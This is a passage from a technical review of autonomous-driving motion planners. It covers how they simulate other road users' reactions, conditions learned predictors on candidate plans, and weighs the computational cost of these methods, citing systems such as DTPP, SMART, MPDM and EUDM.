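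Mertens and colleagues argue that a fixed critical gap suits only drivers who have already stopped. Their small neural network takes four inputs for each pair of conflicting vehicles: the speeds of both vehicles, the distance of the vehicle with priority from the junction, and the distance that the yielding vehicle must cover to get safely through. The yielding vehicle goes only if the network's output is "go" for every vehicle with priority. On recorded traffic from a junction in Aachen, the network predicted 94.5 per cent of these decisions correctly, compared with 86 per cent for the rule in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. In complete simulations of the junction, the predicted crossing order was right for 83.6 per cent of the pairs. Some of the drop presumably comes from errors in the predicted speeds, which affect later decisions.

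This rule works mostly in one direction. *Congestion analysis of unsignalized intersections* (2018) describes cars with priority as crossing "without observing the low-priority stream". If the ego vehicle is waiting on the side road, the planner can therefore use the same forecast of main-road traffic for every plan that keeps the vehicle behind the line. If the ego vehicle has priority, its speed affects which waiting drivers pull out. The asymmetry ends once a vehicle from the side road joins the main road, because the cars behind it then have to follow it.

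Yielding can also delay a chain of vehicles. *Analytically Modeling Unmanaged Intersections with Microscopic Vehicle Interactions* (2018) models a junction where vehicles from conflicting lanes cross in order of arrival. Each vehicle's crossing time depends on the vehicles before it, so a delay to one can pass to vehicles in other lanes. Mertens and colleagues show a scene from Aachen with eight pairs of conflicting vehicles. Forecasting each pair separately, as a yes-or-no decision, would give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but only 14 crossing orders are possible. Many of the combinations would therefore contain forecasts that contradict each other.

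### Independent within a step, linked over a trajectory

Planners that simulate reactions often assume that agents move independently, which sounds like a contradiction. *EPSILON*, a planner that Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested in dense city traffic, shows how both can be true. In the notation used earlier for factorised transitions, its model of one time step is

p(s′ | s, a₀) ≈ p₀(s₀′ | s₀, a₀) ∏ᵢ ∫ pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) πᵢ(aᵢ | s) daᵢ.

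The product runs over the N agents. For each agent, the physics model pᵢ describes where the car will be after one step, given its own state and how hard it brakes or steers. The driver model πᵢ gives the probability of each action, which depends on s, the state of the whole scene, and not only on the agent's own state sᵢ. With the IDM as the driver model, for instance, the action depends on the car ahead.

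If the current scene is known, every agent's next state has its own separate probability, and the probability of the next scene is their product. This holds for one step only. The probability of a scene two steps ahead is a sum over all the scenes that could come in between:

p(s″ | s) = Σ_s′ p(s″ | s′) p(s′ | s).

This sum splits into one sum per agent under the strict independence described earlier, but not with a driver model, because each agent's second step then depends on the whole intermediate scene s′.

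Suppose two cars are driving in a line. The first brakes in step one with a probability of one half. The second brakes in step two if the first has slowed down, and otherwise keeps its speed. Within each step, the cars move independently given the scene at the start of the step. Over both steps, each car has a 50 per cent chance of braking, and treating them as independent gives a 25 per cent chance that the first brakes and the second doesn't, although the real chance is zero.

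Within a step, each agent's new action depends only on the old scene, so the software can still calculate all the actions at the same time and then move all the agents. It has to finish one step before starting the next because the next actions depend on the new positions.

Interactive rules prevent the planner from reusing one plan's forecast for another. The state s that the rules use includes the ego vehicle's state, so two plans that differ at one step can change any agent's action at the next. Some agents will still move exactly as before, such as cars that the effects of the change have not reached yet. But the planner cannot assume this for any given agent, and has to establish it from the rules or run the simulation again.

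### What the planner has to compute again

With reactive agents, the 30 candidate plans in the earlier example need 30 rollouts instead of a single forecast. This is feasible if the rules are simple. Mertens and colleagues' program simulates 15 vehicles for ten seconds in less than 3.5 milliseconds on one processor core, so 30 such rollouts take about a tenth of a second. Their system controls a junction by assigning priorities to connected vehicles, and can compare more than 50 possible assignments in a planning cycle of a fifth of a second.

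The number of rollouts grows quickly when the agents' intentions are uncertain. If four nearby drivers could each do one of three things, such as keep to the lane, turn off or move over, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Each combination needs its own rollout for every plan, because the drivers react to each other as well as to the ego vehicle. Evaluating 30 plans would therefore require 2,430 rollouts, which would take about 8.5 seconds at 3.5 milliseconds each.

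Drivers also differ in whether they react at all. *SUMMIT* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulator for chaotic city traffic and a planner that treats each agent as either attentive or distracted. An attentive agent tries to avoid collisions, while a distracted one follows its path at its current speed whatever the ego vehicle does. The planner cannot observe an agent's type directly, so it estimates it from how the agent has moved. With three possible paths and two types, each agent has six possible hidden states, and four agents together have 1,296 combinations.

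The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of times drivers can choose. If the four drivers could choose again every second for five seconds, the 81 combinations would become 81⁵, or about 3.5 billion sequences. Ding and colleagues avoid this by fixing each agent's intention at the start of a rollout. EPSILON simulates five seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, during which the agents adjust their speed to the traffic but their choice of lane stays fixed. The forecast therefore never includes a driver who starts to turn off and then decides not to.

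At each step, the software also has to find an agent's neighbours before it can apply a rule. The simulator that Kesting and colleagues describe updates the neighbourhoods at the start of every step. In a single lane this is easy, because the cars stay in order and the leader is the next one in the list. At a junction, or among pedestrians, the program may have to consider every pair. *PORCA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018) models pedestrians who choose the velocity closest to their preferred one, subject to one constraint for each other agent they have to avoid. If every agent considers every other, 20 agents have 380 such constraints per step, and 40 agents have 1,560. The running time of the junction simulation by Mertens and colleagues also grows with the square of the number of vehicles. The program has to repeat these searches in every rollout, and also update any collision index like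 the one in Vec-QMDP.

### Rules that depend on the past

All these rules assume that the present positions, speeds and intentions contain everything needed to predict the next step, which is called the Markov property. But some traffic rules also depend on what happened earlier. Where a lane ends, many countries expect drivers to take turns, with one car from the ending lane merging behind each car on the continuing lane. A driver on the continuing lane who has just let someone in may close the gap to the car ahead, while a driver who hasn't should leave room. A snapshot of the road may not show which drivers have already let someone in.

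Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, solve this by adding a record of the relevant history to the state. They start from traffic rules written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". They had already formalized these rules, including the zipper merge, in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020).

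A program then converts each rule into a finite automaton, which is a small device with a limited number of internal states. At every time step, the automaton receives a list of simple facts, such as whether one car is in front of another, and moves to a new internal state accordingly. For a simplified zipper rule, two internal states could be "has not let anyone in yet" and "has let one car in". If q₁, …, q_m are the states of the automata for m rules, the planner works with the combined state

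z = (s, q₁, …, q_m).

The next combined state depends only on the present one and the actions taken, so the Markov property holds again. Without the automata, the planner would have to go through the whole sequence of scenes each time it checked a rule.

Storing a few extra numbers takes little memory, but it multiplies the number of distinct situations. With three automata of four states each, one arrangement of cars can have as many as 64 combined states. A planner can no longer reuse a result just because the cars are in the same places, since their histories may differ. Esterle and colleagues keep the automata separate because merging them into one large automaton would make each update slower.

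The tests simulated merges that began from recorded traffic. The other cars followed the IDM and MOBIL models, and the automata checked only the ego vehicle's behaviour. Planners without the zipper rule broke it in about a quarter of the runs, while those with both the zipper rule and a rule about safe distances never did. If the other drivers also had to follow the zipper rule, the simulation would need a record of each driver's history.

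The simulation can sometimes leave out road users' memory. Kesting and colleagues model drivers who leave longer gaps after being in a traffic jam, but this change takes about five minutes to develop. A driver's preferred gap hardly changes over an eight-second planning horizon, so the planner can treat it as fixed. The pedestrians in Luo and colleagues' model change faster. They lose patience while walking at less than a fifth of their preferred speed, become more willing to take a detour, and recover their patience as soon as they speed up. A plan that blocks a pedestrian for a few seconds can therefore change where that person walks next, so the rollout has to track the pedestrian's patience.

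### When reactions are small enough to ignore

In the IDM, the effect of the car ahead falls with the square of the gap. In the merge example, with both cars at 15 m/s, the car ahead lowers the driver's acceleration by 0.38 m/s² at 40 metres and by 0.06 m/s² at 100 metres. Mertens and colleagues use this when a vehicle has no leader. Their network always needs one as input, so they enter an imaginary car 100 metres ahead, travelling at 100 km/h, which has no real influence.

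A reaction also needs time to move a car. If the ego vehicle changes an agent's acceleration by δ, the agent will be roughly ½δt² away from its old forecast after t seconds. Suppose the agent had an open road until the ego vehicle pulled in ahead of it at the same speed. The IDM then lowers the agent's acceleration by A(g\*/g)², so the displacement stays below a distance d if

g > g\* t √(A/2d).

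The table gives these gaps for d = 1 metre, with the same driver as before.

| Speed of both cars | Desired gap g\* | Gap needed for a 2-second horizon | For 4 seconds | For 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 5 m | 7 m | 14 m | 28 m |
| 5 m/s | 9.5 m | 13 m | 27 m | 54 m |
| 15 m/s | 24.5 m | 35 m | 69 m | 139 m |

The estimate is cautious because it assumes that the driver keeps braking equally hard as the gap opens up. In the merge example, the same method would predict a displacement of about 18 metres after four seconds, nearly three times the simulated one. The estimate is not cautious if the ego vehicle is slower than the agent. If the agent is driving at 15 m/s and the ego vehicle pulls in 5 m/s slower, the desired gap roughly doubles, and so do the distances in the last row.

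Low speed therefore helps only if the gaps between cars do not shrink in proportion. At 5 m/s, a 2-metre gap is far below the 13 metres in the table, and a planner that ignored the cars' reactions would be wrong within a second or two.

A short horizon also limits how many cars react noticeably. Kesting and colleagues report that stop-and-go waves travel backwards through traffic at about 15 km/h, or 4.2 m/s. If a merge disturbs a queue of 5-metre cars moving at 5 m/s with 9.5-metre gaps, and the disturbance travels backwards at 4.2 m/s, it reaches about five cars in eight seconds. If it instead reached one more car in every 0.2-second step, the limit would be 40 cars. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing found that disturbances can grow as they pass back through moderately dense traffic, but according to Treiber and Kesting, a full breakdown takes several minutes to develop, far longer than any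 planning horizon discussed here.

Distance does less to stop the ego vehicle's plan from affecting another driver when that driver is about to make a decision. At 50 km/h, an ego vehicle 83 metres from a junction is six seconds away. A driver on the side road with a critical gap of six seconds will pull out if the ego vehicle is going to arrive in 6.1 seconds, and wait if it will arrive in 5.9. The driver may therefore pull out under one candidate plan and wait under another that differs only by slight braking. The planner can use a single forecast for that driver only if all its candidate plans fall on the same side of the threshold.

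## Where the candidate plan enters a learned predictor

Many planners use neural networks instead of car-following and give-way rules. These networks learn from recorded traffic how drivers respond to each other. A network can encode the scene once for all candidate plans only if the plan enters after the encoder.

Suppose a predictor processes K plans one after another, taking time E to encode the scene and time D to forecast the agents' motion for one plan. The total time is K(E + D) if each plan enters together with the scene, and E + KD if it enters after the encoder.

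The difference is large when E is much greater than D. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives timings for a diffusion planner, a network that starts from random noise and turns it into a trajectory over several passes. On a CPU, encoding the scene took 27.5 milliseconds and each pass after that took 2.3. Generating a trajectory took 119 milliseconds if the encoder ran again on every pass, and 37 if it ran once. These passes refine one trajectory instead of comparing plans, but the same calculation applies to candidate plans. With the same E and D, 30 plans would take 894 milliseconds if the encoder ran again for each plan, and about 97 if it ran once.

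Some predictors generate the future in S consecutive steps, so the planner can supply the ego vehicle's motion one step at a time. The table compares this arrangement with the other two, assuming the hardware can process all K plans in parallel.

| Where the plan enters | Scene encodings | Forecasting work | Forecasting passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the scene | K | K forecasts | 1 |
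| In the decoder | 1 | K forecasts | 1 |
| At each step | 1 | K × S steps | S |

### Encoding the plan with the scene

The simplest way to condition a predictor on a candidate plan is early fusion, which adds the ego vehicle's planned path to the input, next to the agents' past paths and the map. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example. For each agent, its predictor makes two summaries of the surroundings, one from the neighbours' past motion and one from the ego vehicle's plan. It then updates each summary using the other through attention, an operation that weighs how relevant each item in one set is to each item in another.

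After this exchange, even the summary of the past depends on the plan, so the network must repeat the exchange and everything after it for every agent when the plan changes. The planner could reuse only what the network computes before the exchange, such as the encodings of past trajectories. Less is reusable in a predictor that applies attention to the whole input from the first layer, because the plan then influences the representation of every car and lane from that layer on.

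Zhao and colleagues tested how much the plan improves prediction on two sets of recorded traffic. They started with a version of their network that used only the neighbours' past motion. Adding the plan, and combining the two inputs with attention, cut the average error by about 10 per cent on one set and less than 2 per cent on the other. The plan in these tests was the path the ego vehicle actually took, sampled at one point per second. Its driver was also responding to the agents, so the path contains clues about what they did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information that a planner would not have on the road.

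### Causal consistency

Such hindsight can mislead a planner. Suppose that in a set of recordings the ego driver waits for one second, then either merges or stays in lane. During that second, the driver behind the gap makes room in 30 per cent of cases. The ego driver then merges in 90 per cent of the cases with room and 10 per cent of those without. The other driver had therefore made room in 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79 per cent of the recorded merges, but in only 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63) ≈ 5 per cent of the cases without a merge.

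A network that receives the whole plan will learn to give the other driver a 79 per cent chance of making room in the first second if the plan is "wait, then merge", but a 5 per cent chance if it is "wait, then stay". The ego vehicle does the same thing during that second in both plans, so the planner would treat the intention to merge as causing the other driver to give way before the merge begins.

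Causal consistency, the condition from *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* mentioned earlier, rules this out. For two plans τ and τ′ and the agents' motion ξ, it requires that

p(ξ₁, …, ξ_t | τ) = p(ξ₁, …, ξ_t | τ′) whenever τ₁, …, τ_t = τ′₁, …, τ′_t.

Here the subscripts are time steps. In the example, the probability for the first second has to be the same under both plans, and the correct value is 30 per cent.

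The planner in that paper, Tree Policy Planning (TPP), divides the horizon into stages and requires consistency at the end of each stage. A predictor that encodes the ego vehicle's whole trajectory at once can violate this requirement. A predictor that forecasts stage by stage, using only the ego motion up to the end of the current stage, satisfies it as long as the forecast involves no randomness. If the predictor draws random samples, plans with the same beginning must use the same random numbers for that part. Otherwise, one plan might look better only because its simulated drivers were more cooperative by chance.

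### Sharing the beginning of a tree

For the ego vehicle's tree of options, TPP predicts a matching tree of scenarios for the agents. In its tests, both trees had two stages, and the traffic could develop in four ways at each stage, so every complete ego plan had 16 predicted outcomes. TPP then works backwards from the last stage to find the best policy. If r is the ego vehicle's motion in one stage, e what the agents do during that stage, and L the cost of the two together, the expected cost from that stage onwards is

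V(r, e) = L(r, e) + min_r′ E[V(r′, e′)].

The minimum is over the ego vehicle's options r′ for the next stage, and the expectation is over the agents' responses e′. The planner can choose r′ separately for each e, because the vehicle will have observed e by then. This calculation needs causal consistency, because if e depended on r′, the cost of the current stage would depend on a choice the ego vehicle has not made yet.

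Causal consistency also saves computation, because plans that begin the same way can share a forecast for that part. Suppose a tree has five opening manoeuvres of three seconds, each followed by six continuations of five seconds. Forecasting the 30 complete plans separately covers 30 × 8 = 240 seconds of traffic. Forecasting each opening once, and then each continuation, covers 5 × 3 + 30 × 5 = 165 seconds, which is 31 per cent less.

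The saving from sharing forecasts grows with the number of stages. With three options every second for eight seconds, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 plans. Separate forecasts would cover 52,488 seconds, while a tree with shared openings contains only 3 + 9 + … + 6,561 = 9,840 one-second segments, fewer by a factor of 5.3. If each branch splits into b at every stage, K plans need about K × b/(b − 1) segments, almost regardless of the number of stages. Sharing can therefore remove most of the computation that a long horizon adds, but the number of segments still grows in proportion to K, because most of them are in the last stage, where each plan needs its own.

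TPP flattens the ego tree into separate paths, one from the root to each final branch, and conditions a scenario tree on each path. This works with existing predictors, but TPP computes the identical parts of these paths more than once unless the software merges them.

The paper reports runtimes from 2023 for three predictors on an Nvidia 3090 graphics processor, using unoptimised Python code.

| Predictor | Without the ego plan | With the ego plans | Ratio |
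|---|---|---|---|
| Rasterised model | 37 ms | 150 ms | 4 |
| PredictionNet | 75 ms | 5.00 s | 67 |
| AgentFormer | 150 ms | 2.60 s | 17 |

Generating the ego tree took another 30 milliseconds and finding the best policy took 11, so prediction took most of the time in every conditioned version. The ratios differ mainly because each program handles the second stage and the plans differently. PredictionNet uses a single picture of the whole scene, and the program has to redraw the agents in it after the first stage. Redrawing takes most of the five seconds, and the paper suggests that efficient graphics code could cut the predictor's runtime to as little as 5 milliseconds. The rasterised model also starts from pictures, one centred on each agent, but then updates its internal features with a small recurrent network. AgentFormer needed the smallest change, removing the mask that normally keeps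 the ego vehicle's future out of the calculation.

The 67-fold slowdown is therefore poor evidence of how much conditioning must slow a predictor. It does show that a predictor fast enough for a single forecast can become far too slow when it is conditioned on candidate plans without being redesigned.

### The plan as a query

*DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) presents such a redesign. Its planner also builds a tree in two stages, but the plans enter the predictor only in the decoder.

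In the first stage, the planner combines up to three reference paths, such as lane centrelines, with different target speeds to generate up to 30 three-second trajectories. The predictor forecasts how the agents would respond to each trajectory, and a learned cost function ranks the results. The planner keeps the best five, extends each with six continuations to the eight-second horizon, and repeats the prediction and ranking for these 30 branches.

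The encoder runs once, before any of this. It takes the past two seconds of motion for the ego vehicle and ten other agents, and 50 map elements such as lanes and crossings. It turns each of these 61 items into a list of 256 numbers. Three attention layers then add information about the other items to each list.

The decoder retrieves information through attention, which compares a query, a list of numbers, with the stored items to determine how much to take from each. In DTPP, a query represents one agent at one time on one branch of the ego tree. It combines the agent's encoded history, a code for the time step, and an encoding of the ego vehicle's target points on that branch. One attention module applies the query to the 61 encoded items, another applies it to the ego tree, and a small network turns the two results into the agent's predicted position.

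All 30 branches pass through the decoder together, and the network keeps them separate with a mask, which sets the weight of certain items to zero. For a query about branch 7 at two seconds, the mask removes every ego position on the other branches, so each branch gets the forecast it would have had alone. It also removes the ego positions on branch 7 after two seconds, so the forecast for that moment doesn't depend on where the ego vehicle goes later.

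The decoder can also process all time steps at once, because the query contains the time. It can predict an agent's position at four seconds without first predicting its position at three. One pass therefore produces the whole forecast for a planning stage, and the planner needs only two passes in total.

The network is fast, but its decoder predicts each agent from the encoded scene and the ego tree, without access to the futures it predicts for the other agents. In the terms of the earlier table of agent-steps, the agents' future motion responds to the ego vehicle but not to each other. If a merge makes one car brake, the network has to infer the effect on the car behind from the original scene and the ego plan, not from the predicted braking. It also predicts only one future for each branch, so it cannot represent a driver who might either yield or keep going in response to the same plan.

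### Why conditioning added so little time

Huang and colleagues compared this design with an unconditioned and an early-fusion version of the same planner. They ran the networks on an Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics processor and everything else on an AMD 3900X processor. The times below are in milliseconds.

| Version | Encoding | First prediction | Second prediction | Building the tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
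| Unconditioned | 6.8 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 23.0 | 90.6 |
| Early fusion | part of prediction | 300.8 | 275.5 | 23.0 | 599.3 |
| Plan as query | 6.8 | 34.9 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 98.0 |

The early-fusion version has to process the plans one by one. With 30 branches, the first prediction takes about 10 milliseconds per branch, and encoding the scene again probably accounts for nearly 7 of those. The rest of the difference comes from decoding the branches separately instead of together.

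Using the plan as a query adds only 7.4 milliseconds to the unconditioned total. One reason is that thirty branches, with ten agents per branch and one future per agent, amount to just 300 trajectories, and a graphics processor can compute many of them at the same time.

The unconditioned version also seems to do much of the same work. Its first prediction takes 31 milliseconds, while the early-fusion version needs only about 10 to encode the scene and make a complete forecast for one plan. Most of the 31 milliseconds must therefore go to something other than forecasting a single future. That other work probably includes scoring the 30 branches, which is necessary with or without conditioning and is not listed separately in the published breakdown.

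The comparison also has the unconditioned planner predict twice, once for each stage. Such a planner could instead predict the full eight seconds at the start and use the result in both stages. If it avoided the whole second prediction step, its total time would fall to about 61 milliseconds, and conditioning would add 37 milliseconds instead of 7.4. The true difference is probably between these two figures, since the planner would still have to score the second-stage branches.

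The gap would grow with the number of trajectories. With 50 agents and six possible futures for each, an unconditioned forecast would contain 300 trajectories, as many as DTPP computes now, but a forecast conditioned on 30 branches would contain 9,000. The gap would also be wider on a less powerful processor, which would have to process the branches in smaller groups. A decoder in which the agents' futures influence each other would widen it too, because it would have to calculate those influences separately for every branch.

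Pruning keeps the tree small. Without it, each of the 30 first-stage trajectories could have six continuations, for up to 180 branches, and DTPP's runtime rises to 199.6 milliseconds. Prediction accounts for only part of this increase. Huang and colleagues also timed TPP, which used the same predictor and trajectory generator but no pruning or learned cost function, and it took 123.9 milliseconds. The learned cost function therefore adds about 76 milliseconds on a tree of this size.

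Adding the plan late, as a query, did not make the forecasts less accurate than early fusion. The average error over eight seconds was 1.18 metres with the late query and 1.25 metres with early fusion. The unconditioned version had the lowest error, 1.05 metres, but drove worse in closed-loop tests. The errors measure how far the forecast for the chosen plan was from the recorded traffic, so if the planner chose a different trajectory from the one the recorded ego driver took, a correct forecast of the agents' reactions would count as an error.

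A plan can also enter the decoder of a predictor that works with images. *HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a U-Net, a network that compresses a picture of the scene and then expands it into a forecast. The forecast has one grid for each tenth of a second over three seconds. Each grid has 400 × 400 cells, and each cell holds the probability that an agent occupies it. The ego plan, drawn on similar grids, enters during the expansion, so the planner can compress the scene once and repeat only the expansion for each plan.

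The size of the output no longer depends on the number of agents, which helps in crowds, whereas DTPP considers only the ten nearby agents in its input. But the output for each plan has 30 × 400 × 400 = 4.8 million cells, even on an empty road. Yu and colleagues limit the computation by conditioning on only three ego trajectories per planning cycle and searching for variations around them.

### Writing the plan into a step-by-step predictor

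A predictor that generates the future step by step can take account of a plan even if its developers never trained it to. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents such a model for simulating traffic. The model works like a language model, but its tokens are half-second pieces of motion instead of pieces of words. A token might represent driving straight on at a certain speed or starting to turn left. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary that Wu and colleagues compiled from recorded trajectories.

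At each step, the network gives every road user a probability for each token in the vocabulary, based on that road user's earlier tokens and on the road and other road users within 50 metres. The program draws a token for each road user, moves them accordingly, updates which road users are near each other, and starts the next step.

The ego vehicle is one more road user in this model. To test a plan, the software translates it into tokens, eight for a four-second plan. At every step, it replaces the token that the model drew for the ego vehicle with the one from the plan. The model then draws the other road users' next tokens in response to what the ego vehicle has done. INTERACT, the planner of Distelzweig and colleagues, obtains its forecasts this way, without any change to SMART's structure or any new training.

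The translation involves some rounding because the vocabulary is finite. SMART chooses each token relative to the position that the previous tokens have reached, so small errors do not build up.

The substitution is possible because, within a step of the model, each road user's choice is independent of the others' choices given the history so far, as in the driver models of the previous section. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses this factorisation to divide a token model into one factor for the ego vehicle, which a planner can control, and separate factors for the other road users, which represent their natural behaviour.

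According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the token model Trajeglish generates road users' tokens in a fixed order, so that later tokens can depend on earlier ones within the same time step. If a model like this placed the ego vehicle first, the other agents could respond to its plan without a one-step delay. But with 20 agents and 16 steps, the program would have to draw 320 agent tokens one after another, compared with 16 rounds if it drew all the agents' tokens for each step at once.

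Distelzweig and colleagues describe overwriting the ego token as exact conditioning. Strictly, it is an intervention, and the difference matters for the merging example. Let a_t^n be the token of agent n at step t, and a_{<t} all the tokens before that step, with the ego vehicle's taken from the plan. Overwriting gives a future the probability

∏_t ∏_n p(a_t^n | a_{<t}).

Conditioning in the statistical sense would multiply this by the probability that the ego driver would have chosen the planned tokens, ∏_t p(a_t^ego | a_{<t}), and rescale the result so that the probabilities of all futures add up to one. This factor gives more weight to futures in which a human driver would have been likely to follow the plan. In the example, it would weight the futures with room by 0.9 and those without by 0.1, which raises the probability of room from 30 to 79 per cent. Overwriting leaves the factor out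 and keeps the correct figure of 30 per cent. Overwriting is also causally consistent if plans with the same beginning share their random draws, because no ego token can affect anything before its own step.

Some hindsight remains after overwriting. Human drivers often merge because of a cue that the recordings do not contain, such as eye contact or a wave. A model trained on their merges may therefore learn that the car behind usually continues to make room once a merge has begun. If the planner writes a forced merge into the sequence, the model may predict more cooperation than the ego vehicle would get. The forecast is also less reliable for plans that human drivers rarely attempt, because the training data contain few examples of how others respond.

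### The price of sequential steps

DTPP computes all time steps of a forecast together, but a token model must finish each step before starting the next. Wu and colleagues report that SMART takes 5 to 20 milliseconds per step, and less than 10 on average. An eight-second forecast needs 16 steps, so it would take 80 to 320 milliseconds even if the hardware could process every candidate plan at the same time. INTERACT takes 172 milliseconds to forecast five seconds, which is within the same range per step.

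Each step would take longer still if the model had to process the whole past again, so it stores intermediate results. In an attention layer, each token has a key, which the network compares with queries, and a value, which it passes on if the key and query match. If each token can use information only from earlier ones, adding a new token does not change the old keys and values, so the program can cache them.

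Wu and colleagues give the remaining work per step as proportional to

N × T_past + N × R + N²,

where N here counts all road users including the ego vehicle, T_past is the number of earlier tokens, and R is the number of road pieces. With 20 road users, 16 earlier tokens and 50 relevant road pieces for each of them, this comes to 320 + 1,000 + 400 = 1,720 comparisons. Without the cache, the model would have to repeat most of the calculation for all the earlier steps as well, up to about 16 times as much work.

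The cache holds results from past steps, so plans can share it only until they diverge. *RoboJEPA* (2026) shares a cache this way for robots that compare many action sequences before they move. At the start of each planning call, the network processes the robot's observations once, and all the candidates use the same stored keys and values. Each prediction step then processes only the new tokens. A driving planner with a tree of plans could do the same at every fork by starting each new branch from its parent's cache.

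After two plans separate, the program has to predict everything that follows separately for each. The terms N × R and N² describe relations between road users and their present surroundings, which the program has to recalculate at each step for each plan. With 30 separate plans, the 1,720 comparisons per step become 51,600. Caching therefore helps most when the recorded history is long and the forecast is short.

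*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) combines a shared encoding with step-by-step prediction in another way. Its network predicts how its internal representation of the scene would change under each candidate plan, rather than predicting the agents' trajectories. All candidates start from the same encoded scene, but the network adjusts this starting point using a summary of the entire plan before it predicts the first step. Two plans with the same first two seconds can therefore have different forecasts from the beginning. This means the design does not guarantee causal consistency, and a planner could not safely share the opening steps between branches.

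The other way to save time is to use fewer steps. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) describes a predictor that represents each stretch of motion by 24 continuous numbers instead of a token from a fixed vocabulary. The predictor feeds these numbers directly into the next step and caches the keys and values from earlier steps. The reported timings are for six-second forecasts with six possible futures and no ego plan, run on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor.

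| Predictor | Length of a step | Number of steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, an encoder-decoder model | – | – | 35.6 ms |
| DONUT, a step-by-step model | 1 s | 6 | 126.7 ms |
| MoCAR | 1 s | 6 | 97.9 ms |
| MoCAR | 1.5 s | 4 | 66.8 ms |

With steps of equal length, MoCAR is 23 per cent faster than DONUT, which generates each piece of trajectory, refines it and encodes it again before continuing. Lengthening the steps saves more time, because both versions of MoCAR take a little over 16 milliseconds per step, making the total time almost proportional to the number of steps. Even the faster version takes nearly twice as long as QCNet.

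Longer steps hardly affected accuracy. The final position error of the best of the six forecasts was 1.18 metres with one-second steps, 1.17 with 1.5-second steps and 1.20 with three-second steps. But these tests compare forecasts with recorded traffic, so they don't measure whether agents react in time to the planner's own plan, which a planner also needs. If the planner overwrote the ego vehicle's motion in such a model, an agent could respond only at the start of the next step. With 1.5-second steps, a car travelling at 15 m/s could cover more than 22 metres before it reacted to a merge that began just after the start of a step. A car in an IDM simulation would start to brake within 0.2 seconds.

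## Predicting once per manoeuvre instead of once per trajectory

Besides making each forecast faster, a planner can make fewer of them. Of 30 candidate plans, ten may move into the left lane and differ only by a few centimetres or tenths of a second. The driver behind would probably respond to all ten in much the same way. Several planners therefore treat such trajectories as one manoeuvre and forecast other road users' reactions once for the whole group, although the shared forecast may be wrong for some of the trajectories.

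### A few driving policies

In *MPDM*, Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues let the ego vehicle choose from only a few policies, an approach they called multipolicy decision making. Each policy is a complete controller for one manoeuvre, such as keeping to the lane at a safe distance from the car ahead, or changing lanes to the left or right.

The planner discards policies that don't apply, such as moving right from the rightmost lane. It simulates each remaining policy once, so three policies need only three rollouts. Each rollout covers ten seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds, and the other cars react to the traffic around them. The planner then scores the outcomes on criteria such as progress and comfort, and switches to the best policy. It doesn't need separate candidates for different speeds, because each policy adjusts the ego vehicle's speed to the traffic during the rollout.

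The planner chooses a policy only about once a second, but the chosen policy runs as a controller 30 to 50 times a second, so it can brake for a car that pulls in ahead without waiting for the next choice. Choosing once a second would be dangerously slow if the vehicle followed a fixed trajectory between choices. Cunningham and colleagues measured the computing time with up to 20 policies and found that it grew in proportion to the number of policies and the length of the horizon.

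Their real car overtook a slower one 14 times on a closed test track. They tested merging only in simulation. There, the ego vehicle pulled into a gap that was too small at first, because its rollout predicted that the car behind would slow down. With the reactions switched off, it waited for two cars to pass. The simulated drivers followed the same model the planner used to predict them, so this test could not show what happens when a driver reacts differently.

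The original planner also treated each of the other drivers' policies as known. *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction* (Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates them from up to 30 seconds of each car's past motion. On 67 recorded trajectories, the estimate was right more than 85 per cent of the time once a car had completed half its manoeuvre. The planner draws samples from these estimates, each assigning a policy to each nearby car, and simulates every ego policy with every sample. Four ego policies and ten samples would take 40 rollouts.

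The method has been used commercially. *Autonomy at Scale* (2023), a white paper from the self-driving vehicle developer May Mobility, describes MPDM as the company's decision-making software.

In these planners, each vehicle's policy stays the same throughout a rollout, except that a car can return to lane keeping after a lane change. This rules out some ordinary plans. Suppose a slower car beside the ego vehicle blocks it from moving left. The sensible plan is to spend a few seconds passing that car and then change lanes. MPDM can simulate only an immediate lane change, which fails, or staying in lane for the whole horizon. It can't find a workable lane change until the ego vehicle has passed the other car.

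### One change of policy per planning cycle

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching*, addressed this with a planner called EUDM, which lets the ego vehicle change its policy once within the horizon. The eight-second horizon has four two-second stages, and the ego vehicle follows one action, such as keeping its lane, in each.

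The first stage continues whatever the vehicle is already doing. If it could then choose freely among three actions at each of the other three stages, there would be 3³ = 27 sequences. With at most one change, it can keep the current action throughout, or switch to one of the two others at the second, third or fourth stage, which makes 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 sequences. In general, with |A| actions and h stages, the number is

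1 + (|A| − 1)(h − 1).

This number grows linearly with the number of stages, whereas the number of unrestricted sequences grows exponentially. EPSILON, the later planner by Ding and colleagues, combines three styles of speed control with up to three lanes, giving up to nine actions, and has five one-second stages. With nine actions, the formula gives 33 sequences, compared with 9⁴ = 6,561 without the restriction.

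Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that human drivers rarely plan to change their minds back and forth. The vehicle can still carry out a longer series of manoeuvres, because the planner starts again every 0.05 seconds and can add another change each time. But the planner cannot evaluate such a series in advance. Overtaking takes two changes, one to move out and one to move back in, so the vehicle may pull out before the planner has checked whether there will be room to return.

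### Choosing which intentions to simulate

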